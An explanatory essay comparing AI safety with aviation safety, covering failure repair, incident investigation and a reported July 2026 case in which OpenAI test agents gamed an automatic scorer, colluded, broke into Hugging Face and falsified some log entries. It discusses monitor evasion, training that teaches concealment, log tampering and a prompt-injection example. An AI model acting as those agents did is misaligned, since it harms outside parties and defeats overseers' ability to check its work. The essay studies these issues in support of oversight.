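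| Tasks completed | Common fault | Rare faults remaining | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Present | 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 100,000 | Fixed | About 9,900 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 million | Fixed | About 3,700 | About 1 in 2,700 |

The first repair halves the failure rate, but the next hundred or so lower it by about 1%. A developer who expected the early progress to continue would badly overestimate later gains.

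Repair may still work for AI. A popular service can complete ten million tasks quickly, while the world's airlines take about three months to make that many flights. If each failure is visible and does limited harm, that volume will expose many of the rare faults. One repair may also remove many faults, because a model can apply a general lesson to cases it was never shown. People who expect alignment to go well often count on such generalization, and their hope is reasonable. But a model can get better at understanding what its users want without becoming more reliably disposed to do it.

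A high volume of use does not help with a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears. The developer needs to find such a fault before it appears in use.

### Failures that leave no later attempt

No plane crash can kill everyone, so aviation's record contains no failure that ended the process of repair. We therefore can't use that record to judge whether AI could cause such a failure. LeCun's claim that mistakes will not wipe out humanity is an assumption, and he needs grounds for it other than the comparison with aircraft.

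Software has already produced failures of this kind on a small scale. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost so much money in about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading that it did not survive as an independent company. Other trading firms were still in business and could learn from its failure. If an AI system killed everybody, or took control permanently, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

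The usual reply is that small failures will come first and developers will learn from them how to avoid large ones. This depends on AI improving gradually. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes a path like this, in which AI systems can do a somewhat larger share of human tasks each year. Weaker systems would then misbehave in ways people could stop, and developers would have years to study them before any system was able to take over.

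Experience with real AI systems has reassured some of the people who worried most. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, many people working with AI in the 2010s thought alignment might have to succeed on the first try, and some researchers now think most of the work is done. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

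People learn from small failures only if they interpret them correctly. In 1953, de Havilland's test cabin cracked at the corner of a window, just where the cabin in the water tank would tear open a year later. The engineers saw the crack but concluded from the number of cycles that the Comet was safe. An AI system with aims of its own might also have reason to hide its small failures. The blogger Scott Alexander objected to Decker's comparison, arguing that AI agents, unlike aircraft, pursue goals.

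Barak offers a different reply, which does not depend on warnings coming first. He argues that the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's current weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but stronger countries now hold it in check. He thinks AI systems that follow their instructions could do the same to one that does not, so that people could recover from a failure that would otherwise be final. This defence requires the well-behaved systems to be much stronger in total, and it fails if they all share the same fault, which is quite possible if their developers trained them in similar ways.

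Developers who rely on repair therefore have a strong reason to make the worst failures happen where they can do no harm. The cabin in the tank at Farnborough failed as completely as the one over Elba, and nobody was hurt. Similarly, an AI developer can give an agent the chance to misbehave in a sealed copy of a company's network, with fake money and fake files. De Havilland's first test shows why a developer learns little from a good result without evidence that the agent would behave the same way outside the sealed network.

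## The objection that AI agents pursue goals and aircraft do not

An AI agent may act differently when it recognises a test. Some critics think this undermines the comparison with aircraft, because the methods that made aircraft safe mostly assume that nothing on board is working against them. Engineers could test a cabin in a water tank to learn how cabins would hold up in flight, because metal cracks the same way whether or not it is being tested.

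The objection has two main versions. One is that punishing an agent for its errors may teach it to hide them. The other is that safety engineers deal with random faults in parts they understand, whereas an AI system has a few parts that nobody understands well and that may act against their operators.

### Punishing errors

Scott Alexander made the argument about punishment in September 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in reply to Decker's comparison with aircraft repairs. Alexander imagines that Decker has fallen into Hell, where demons who are stronger than him but much slower put him to work as a clerk. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, and after a while he does neither. Then they decide to make a million copies of him with super-strength. Decker asks what will stop the copies from revolting. The demons reply that beatings have worked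 so far and they will deal with new problems as they come up.

Decker has not tried to escape for months, but the demons could punish him throughout that time. They are using his behavior from those months to predict what he will do when they can't.

Decker might answer that an AI system is not a resentful prisoner, and that its mistakes are more like a clerk's typing errors, which training removes. Alexander replies that nobody knows in detail what training removes. A penalty makes a behaviour rarer, but could do so in several ways. A child punished for stealing cookies may come to believe that stealing is wrong, or may just learn to steal when his parents are out, and they would see fewer thefts in either case.

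An example with invented numbers shows when training would favour hiding. Suppose developers give an agent an impossible task, and award 1 point for apparent success, −1 for cheating that they detect, and 0 for admitting failure. If they catch 80% of the cheating, an agent that cheats scores −0.6 on average, and training pushes it towards honesty. If the agent finds a way to hide its cheating so that they catch only 30%, it averages +0.4, and training pushes it to cheat more. The penalty works only if the agent gives up cheating before it finds a good way to hide it. Whether it does depends on the training process, and we can't settle that with a story about demons. Alexander himself concludes only that AI belongs somewhere between aircraft and people, and that we don't know where.

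### Opaque parts and untrustworthy employees

Buck Shlegeris, who works on preventing AI systems from subverting their developers' safety measures, made the engineering argument in Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*. Safety engineers mostly work on complicated systems whose parts they understand, and accidents tend to come from unexpected interactions between those parts. An AI agent has a much simpler layout, with one model, some tools and a modest amount of ordinary software. But the model does most of the agent's work, and nobody can read its learned parameters the way an engineer reads a drawing of a pump.

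Shlegeris also objects that safety engineering "mostly isn't adversarial", while much of his concern is about AI systems that work against the people running them. He thinks the closest comparison is with an employee who abuses the access their job requires, such as a bank teller who steals from customers' accounts. The bank can't prevent this by removing all access, because the teller needs some to work. The teller also has a strong reason not to get caught, since the bank would fire them, and a misaligned AI system would be in a similar position.

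The comparison with employees also has weaknesses. Employers usually know more about what might tempt a person than developers know about what might motivate a model. More importantly, copies of a model may share a motive, which in aviation terms would be a common-cause failure. It is very unlikely that 90% of a large company's staff are spies, but if one copy of a model is scheming against its developer, the other copies may well be too.

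Shlegeris made a similar argument in an online discussion of safety cases. These are structured arguments, common in aviation and nuclear power, that a system's risk is acceptably low. One researcher replied that developers cannot make such an argument for a powerful AI system because they lack skills that alignment research exists to develop, not because of a permanent feature of AI. If developers could show that a system was not trying to work against them, they would not need to treat it as an opponent. Shlegeris accepted this, and agreed that it is horrifying how much less assurance people demand of AI than of a single airliner. The objection therefore counts against borrowing aviation's methods, but it does not justify a lower standard than aviation's.

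### Faults that adapt and faults that do not

Engineers distinguish safety, protection against unintended harm, from security, protection against people who intend harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means noise has garbled the message. This works well against noise but is useless against someone who intercepts the message, changes it and calculates a new checksum to match. To stop that person, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

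Lin and colleagues classify misaligned AI as a safety problem because no malicious person caused it. That is a sensible way to sort problems by origin, but it could mislead someone choosing a safeguard, because that choice depends more on whether the fault adapts to the safeguard than on whether anyone intended it. An agent that looks for ways around a check would get past a checksum as easily as a human attacker would.

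Adaptive faults are hard to guard against even in tiny systems. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss the schemes computers use to prove their identity to each other, which involve exchanging only two to five messages. One published scheme had a disastrous flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped design, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen. Ordinary engineers have to cope with Murphy's law, under which whatever can go wrong eventually will, but the designers of these schemes faced an opponent who could alter the messages at will and choose the worst moment to do it.

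An opponent also invalidates the calculations behind aviation's low failure probabilities, which assume that components fail independently. Two independent hydraulic pumps will almost never fail in the same hour by chance, but a saboteur who wants the aircraft to crash will disable both.

### Hijackers and the cockpit door

Aviation has faced opponents too. One reader of Decker's post pointed out that his examples all resemble metal fatigue, and that the attacks of September 2001 were a different kind of failure. Fatigue is hard to predict, but publishing an inspection schedule does not change how a crack grows. Airlines based their hijacking procedures on the assumption that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. The attackers in 2001, who wanted to crash the planes, exploited that assumption.

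Shortly after the attacks, the FAA introduced reinforced cockpit doors with sophisticated locks, according to Security Buyer's *Germanwings crash raises concerns about cockpit door security*. Such a door contributed to the crash of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, on 24 March 2015. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes the sequence in its *Final Report* (2016), using the flight recorders. The captain left the cockpit during the cruise, and less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and ignored the buzzer, the knocking and calls from air traffic control. The recorder picked up violent blows on the door, which was built to withstand them. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people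 aboard.

The door worked as designed and kept people out of the cockpit. Its designers had planned for attackers in the cabin, but this attacker was a pilot. Some airlines already guarded against this by requiring a member of the cabin crew to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left. Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not require it, according to Euronews (2015). The rule relies on the second person having different intentions from the first, which is a safe assumption for two people but a much less safe one for two copies of the same model.

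The crash also bears on Alexander's argument about punishment. The co-pilot had symptoms of mental illness for about three months without contacting any of the doctors who certify pilots as fit to fly. BEA concluded that the certification process, which relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, had failed to keep him from flying. It listed possible reasons, including his probable fear of losing the right to fly and the lack of insurance against the lost income. The investigators therefore recommended reducing the consequences of losing a licence, as well as evaluating pilots' mental health better. Even in an industry that others admire for its reporting culture, a penalty suppressed reports of a problem and left the problem in place.

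### What the agents did in the Hugging Face incident

Until recently, people argued about scheming AI agents mostly from thought experiments and small tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures hacking ability. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 then took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which outside researchers wrote after examining the agents' records at OpenAI.

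Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the problems, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got those answers. They therefore tried to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of the entries, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

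Alexander asks whether aircraft ever falsify unflattering entries in their flight recorders. They don't, which is partly why investigators can trust the recorders. The agents' conduct is very hard to describe as a random fault, because they kept to one aim for days, divided up the work, and tried new approaches when old ones failed. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely stopped them.

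The incident also weakens one reassuring part of the comparison with employees. In 2024, Shlegeris argued that AI systems have the advantage of being unable to act without their developer's knowledge, while employees can go home and talk to each other. But OpenAI's agents talked to each other, and the company took about a week to discover that they had breached Hugging Face.

The evidence about shared motives is more mixed. Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, over 90% joined in, which is what one would fear from copies of the same model. But only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched used the board, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

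Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Alexander quotes her as saying that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an informed impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. The agents lacked some of what Alexander's story requires. They hid evidence from an automatic scorer but took few steps to hide anything from people, and they never discussed copying themselves to computers that OpenAI did not monitor.

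### The reply that most failures are ordinary errors

People who still like the comparison with aircraft can answer that one dramatic incident says little about the usual way AI systems fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running models on the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's error consists of bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes. For example, a coding task might have one automatic test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If an agent fails every time, its error is 1, all of it bias. If it fails half the time, its error and its average score are both 0.5. The squared bias is then (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the other 0.25 is variance.

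Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

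This is decent evidence that many failures are ordinary errors, but it can't rule out hidden aims. If the agent in the coding example fails one run in ten, its error is 0.1. Squared bias makes up 0.01 of that, and variance makes up the other 0.09, or 90% of the error. The split would be the same if the agent had failed on purpose each time it failed. The method measures whether outcomes vary, and an agent with a steady aim can produce varied outcomes, as the agents at OpenAI did when they tried one approach after another.

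The researchers also believe that their tasks rewarded roughly what they wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. An impossible problem with an automatic scorer, for example, rewards the wrong thing because an agent can earn the points only by cheating.

### Test conditions and retraining

OpenAI's defence is partly that the conditions were unusual. The models ran without the safeguards it uses in its public products, and some had far more computing power than customers can buy, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company did not intend to release.

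Alexander gives this reply some support in a footnote. He cites a small but growing body of research in which models that learn to cheat on automatically scored training tasks do not seem to immediately carry the habit over to other kinds of work. He accepts that this makes the incident slightly weaker evidence, and says he worries less about one badly built test than about the overall direction of training.

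The defence has limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. And the misbehaviour could do harm without carrying over into ordinary use, because Hugging Face was a real company outside the test.

A better reply is that a developer can change a model's habits faster than anyone can retrain a dishonest bank teller. OpenAI told reporters that it had patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it had observed, in which a model earns its score in a way the developers did not intend. But that leaves out any hacks OpenAI did not observe, which are the ones that matter to Alexander's argument. He also points out that the models in the incident had already been through ordinary alignment training, including training towards honesty.

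### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

Developers could look for goal-directed failures by changing what an agent stands to gain. For example, they could give it two versions of a coding task, one in which altering a certain file raises its score and one in which it doesn't. An agent that alters the file by mistake should do so about equally often in both. If it alters the file mainly when that raises its score, a mistake is a less likely explanation. The Hugging Face incident looks more like goal-directed failure, since Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22%, where honest work was least likely to succeed.

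Developers could test whether an agent hides its misbehavior by varying whether it has reason to think anybody is checking. If it breaks a rule in 1% of runs under both conditions, the cause is probably carelessness. If it breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs when it expects a check and in 3% when it does not, it has learned to follow the rule more often when it expects a check. The test works only if the agent believes the set-up.

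When developers retrain an agent, they can also keep one method of detecting misbehaviour out of the training and use it only afterwards. Suppose the ordinary monitor caught 100 cases of cheating before retraining and 5 after. If the reserved method also finds a large drop, the agent is probably cheating less. If it finds as many cases as before, the training has mostly taught the agent to avoid the monitor.

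Such experiments could show what a particular model does, but finding out which kind of failure dominates in general would require records from many systems in ordinary use. METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to examine the apparent motives behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to one observation than to 700, because they ran mostly on the same model, faced the same test and encouraged each other. The records would also need to include how much harm each failure did, because ordinary errors could be a thousand times as common as deliberate misbehaviour and still do less damage.

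## The proposal to investigate and report AI failures as aviation does

Aviation has kept systematic records of its failures for decades, and official investigators study the worst of them. Several writers want the same for AI, and since July 2026 they have had a real case to cite, the Hugging Face attack.

### How aviation investigates

Countries investigate crashes under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The annex distinguishes accidents, which involve death, serious injury or major damage to the aircraft, from incidents, less serious events that affected safety or could have. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still punish people or award damages in separate proceedings.

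The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives, so American investigators usually take part when a Boeing crashes abroad. The lead country should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if it can. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

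In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the board often has to criticize the FAA, which is part of that department. The law requires an investigation of civil aircraft accidents and allows the board's investigators to enter the site, inspect records, test parts, and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. The operator must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes them over.

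The board mainly makes recommendations and can't fine anybody or ground a fleet. Congress also barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to fear what investigators write.

When the NTSB investigates an accident, it lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions supply technical experts, because few other people know the aircraft as well. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the conclusions itself.

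### Recorders and confidential reports

A recent American airliner carries a flight data recorder that stores at least 88 kinds of measurement from the last 25 hours. A second recorder stores the sound in the cockpit, but on most aircraft it has held only the last two hours, though newer rules call for 25. Investigators have lost evidence because of the two-hour limit. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time and it recorded over the whole event.

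Recorders help after a serious accident, but aviation relies on people to report near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

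The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, collects the reports. The reports are confidential, but the people who file them give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details.

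People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA may still record a violation, but it does not suspend a pilot's licence or impose a fine if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

### The case for copying aviation

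In an article on airlines, Higgins credits this kind of reporting with catching problems before they become accidents, and offers it as a model for the AI industry. The idea is attractive because a company's own engineers will usually see a dangerous near miss long before a regulator does.

The immunity would be hard to copy, though. Pilots value it because the FAA could otherwise take away their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired or exposing their employer to a lawsuit, so an AI scheme would have to protect them from their employers as well as from the government.

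Aviation investigators trace a pilot's slip back through working conditions and supervision to management decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes tracing AI agents' failures through a similar chain of causes. It sorts the causes into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in which the system was working, and errors in how the agent understood its situation or decided what to do.

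Suppose a web page contains hidden text that tells an agent to send its user's private files to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The developer's software failed to filter the text, the page was malicious, and the agent mistook the text for an instruction from its user. Each of these causes suggests a different repair by different people. A news story about the leak would not help much with any of them. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents depend mostly on public information and voluntary reports, so they usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

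The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal hub for AI incident reports, but reporting to it would also be voluntary. Voluntary reporting would probably be enough for near misses that a company is happy to discuss, but it would be less useful for an embarrassing failure whose explanation is in the company's private records.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI therefore want investigators who can demand those records. In a Guardian article of September 2026, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, they point out that government experts with legal powers arrive after a plane crash, a derailment or a chemical plant explosion. Nobody with both the mandate and the expertise did so after the Hugging Face attack. They propose a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists.

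The proposal would also limit investigations. They would open only after clear triggers and cover only the incident, one agency would take priority over others, and the law would protect some confidential information. These limits partly answer the industry's likely objection that a general right to search an AI company would expose its trade secrets.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack was an incident rather than an accident in aviation's terms, since nobody was hurt, but outsiders still investigated it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August 2026, four weeks after agreeing terms with the company. According to OpenAI's report, it also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the main findings of its own investigation.

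According to METR, the investigators were to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated and hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

| | NTSB after an aircraft accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
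| Who starts the investigation | The NTSB, as the law requires | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators |
| Access to records | Inspection and subpoena | Investigators could ask, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts |
| Witnesses | The NTSB can compel testimony | Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth |
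| Testing the equipment | Investigators can test the parts | They could run one of the two models, but not the one mainly responsible |
| Control of the published text | The NTSB | OpenAI could remove any information that was not public |
| Remedies | The NTSB issues recommendations, and the Transportation Department must reply | OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope |

METR's investigation left out important matters. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May and that they kept breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not investigate either. It also did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or how training had produced the behaviour. A comparable air-crash investigation would reconstruct much of the flight but leave out the aircraft's design and maintenance.

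According to The Decoder, METR had said that investigators should run every model involved, interview staff, search the training data for similar episodes, and ideally retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, investigators got the interviews and transcripts but had no chance to find out where the behaviour came from, which a developer would most need to know to prevent it.

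Critics thought the terms too narrow. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that trade secrets made wider access impossible. In remarks the institute published, she said that nuclear and aircraft companies have secrets too, and outsiders can still examine their systems. Arnold and Llerena objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

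The inquiry's defenders also have some good points. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, and the investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also worked quickly, which matters because an AI company may replace a model twice in the year or more that an NTSB investigation of a major accident often takes.

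Needing a company's consent can influence what investigators write, even when everyone behaves well. METR says in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators do not need to be invited back, which is probably the best argument for giving someone legal powers to investigate AI failures.

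A company that refused to answer would then face consequences. After the attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company declined to answer (Fortune, 2026). It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki.

### What an AI flight recorder must hold

An AI company can record far more about an agent than an airline can about a pilot. Much of the record already exists because the software produces it anyway. The question is whether somebody keeps the right parts, and Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. For an agent like those in the Hugging Face attack, that would mean at least:

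- the user's request and the developer's standing instructions to the model
- the exact version of the model, its settings, and the software around it
- the chain of thought
- every command, its result and the time of each
- the web pages, files and messages from other agents that it read, as they were at the time
- a working copy of the model, so that investigators can run it again.

OpenAI's records fell short of this in some ordinary ways. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but no times for its individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Resets of the agents' working environments had also removed small pieces from most transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model that carried out most of the attack, so nobody could observe it in a similar situation again.

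The chain of thought is a bit like the cockpit voice recording. It can reveal why an agent did something, but the reasons the model wrote down may not be the ones it acted on. Developers can also make it less reliable through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for thoughts about cheating led it to hide its bad behaviour. A developer who wants an accurate record should therefore avoid training the model to produce innocent-looking thoughts.

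Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings outside an investigation, partly so that pilots will speak freely. An AI recorder would also need restrictions, since it would hold users' private requests and the company's secrets.

There is also far too much for people to read, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a bias the NTSB does not have to look for in the equipment that plays back its recordings. One summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously when it submitted code with stolen credentials and a misleading description. The investigators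 did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out.

### When the agent can change the record

In at least one air crash, somebody probably disabled a flight recorder on purpose. In December 1997 SilkAir flight 185 dived into a river in Indonesia, killing all 104 people aboard. The voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive, and the data recorder stopped later, also before the dive. Indonesia's investigators could not determine the cause, and their disagreement with the NTSB, which had helped them, is still unresolved. The NTSB thought that somebody had probably disconnected the voice recorder intentionally and that the captain had most likely put the aircraft into the dive.

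The captain could at most have switched the recorders off, but an agent with enough access to a computer can also rewrite the records on it. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some transcripts. The cases that investigators found were obvious tests, and more careful falsifications would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by its own account, agents had administrator access to the machines that held the board by 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, but can't rule it out.

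If an agent cannot edit its log and the log shows no sign of concealment, the agent probably concealed nothing. But when agents can edit their logs, an honest agent and one that erased every sign of concealment would both leave a clean log. The investigators of this incident sensibly reply that they would expect agents capable of perfect erasure to have left some partly successful attempts along the way, and they found none. That argument will get weaker as agents become more capable, because a better agent might need fewer attempts.

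A partial remedy is to make later changes to the log visible. The recorder can attach a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If somebody alters entry 50, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the recorder should regularly send the latest one to an outside organization, which can then detect the change.

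The codes protect an entry only once it is in the log. If an agent makes the system record one command while running another, the codes will preserve a false entry. To catch that, the company needs a separate record made by the machine that receives the command, and somebody has to compare the two. Each record must also be protected from the agent in a different way. If one stolen administrator password gives access to both, the company has a common-cause failure, much as an airliner would if one switch turned off both recorders.

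Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach is more important than making it detailed. The record should go to a computer for which the agent has no credentials, and investigators should treat any unexplained gap as an incident in itself. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to trigger resets that would have wiped their recent activity. METR saw no evidence that they succeeded, but an investigator might dismiss a reset that looks like an ordinary technical fault.

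### Reporting laws and proposed investigators

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to report within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have annual independent audits.

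The deadlines are short, but the definition of an incident matters more. SB 53 covers several events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on the deception clause. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether the clause covers that. Arnold and Llerena say they have long worried that the legal reporting requirements are insufficient.

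Europe's AI Act goes further in some respects. According to Fortune, providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. OpenAI filed a report about the hijacked wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it received the report.

The California and New York laws call for incident reports but do not create a body like the NTSB to investigate them. By September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in Congress, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would open a confidential reporting channel to developers and the public. It would also override the state laws, and it does not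 protect employees who use the channel, although such protection is what made pilots willing to report.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to suspend a dangerous model and would make companies preserve models and operating data for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The preservation requirement is the closest equivalent in these proposals to an airline's duty to preserve wreckage. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the session.

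The proposal closest to Arnold and Llerena's came in the same month. On 18 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties wanted such a board after a series of technology outages. It was not clear that Congress would support the bill. At a House hearing on 2 December, members of a cybersecurity subcommittee indicated that existing law might be enough, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

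The United States has already tried something similar for cybersecurity. President Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and a committee chairman told Congress that it was expected to respond to intrusions as the NTSB responds to crashes. But the board could not issue subpoenas, it was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and many of its members had other jobs in government or the industry. It completed three reviews. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports.

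A president can easily do this to a board created by executive order, but it would be harder with one that Congress had created and funded. The earlier board was also supposed to resemble the NTSB, so anyone judging the new bill should check whether it makes the board permanent and lets it compel evidence.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

Even very good records are useless if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American air disaster since 2001.

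The helicopter was on an official route that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. In its urgent recommendations of March 2025, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the maximum permitted height might pass only 75 feet below an airliner descending to that runway. It also reviewed records of earlier encounters from October 2021 to December 2024.

| Airliners near the airport, October 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
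| --- | --- |
| Commercial flights arriving or departing | 944,179 |
| Encounters with a helicopter less than one nautical mile away and less than 400 feet above or below | 15,214 |
| Encounters less than 1,500 feet away and less than 200 feet above or below | 85 |

The wider kind of encounter happened about 13 times a day, and the closer kind about twice a month. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the FAA could have used this information at any time to see there was a problem. In January 2026, the board concluded that much of the responsibility lay with the FAA, for placing the route so close to the approach, for not regularly reviewing the route and the available data, and for failing to act on earlier recommendations. It also criticized the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

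This was a failure of the reporting culture that people want AI companies to imitate. Pilots had reported close calls, and radar had recorded thousands more. But a list of 15,214 encounters does not by itself show which route to close, and closing one would inconvenience the Army and controllers trying to keep traffic moving. Somebody with the authority to close the route needed to look at the data and accept that inconvenience.

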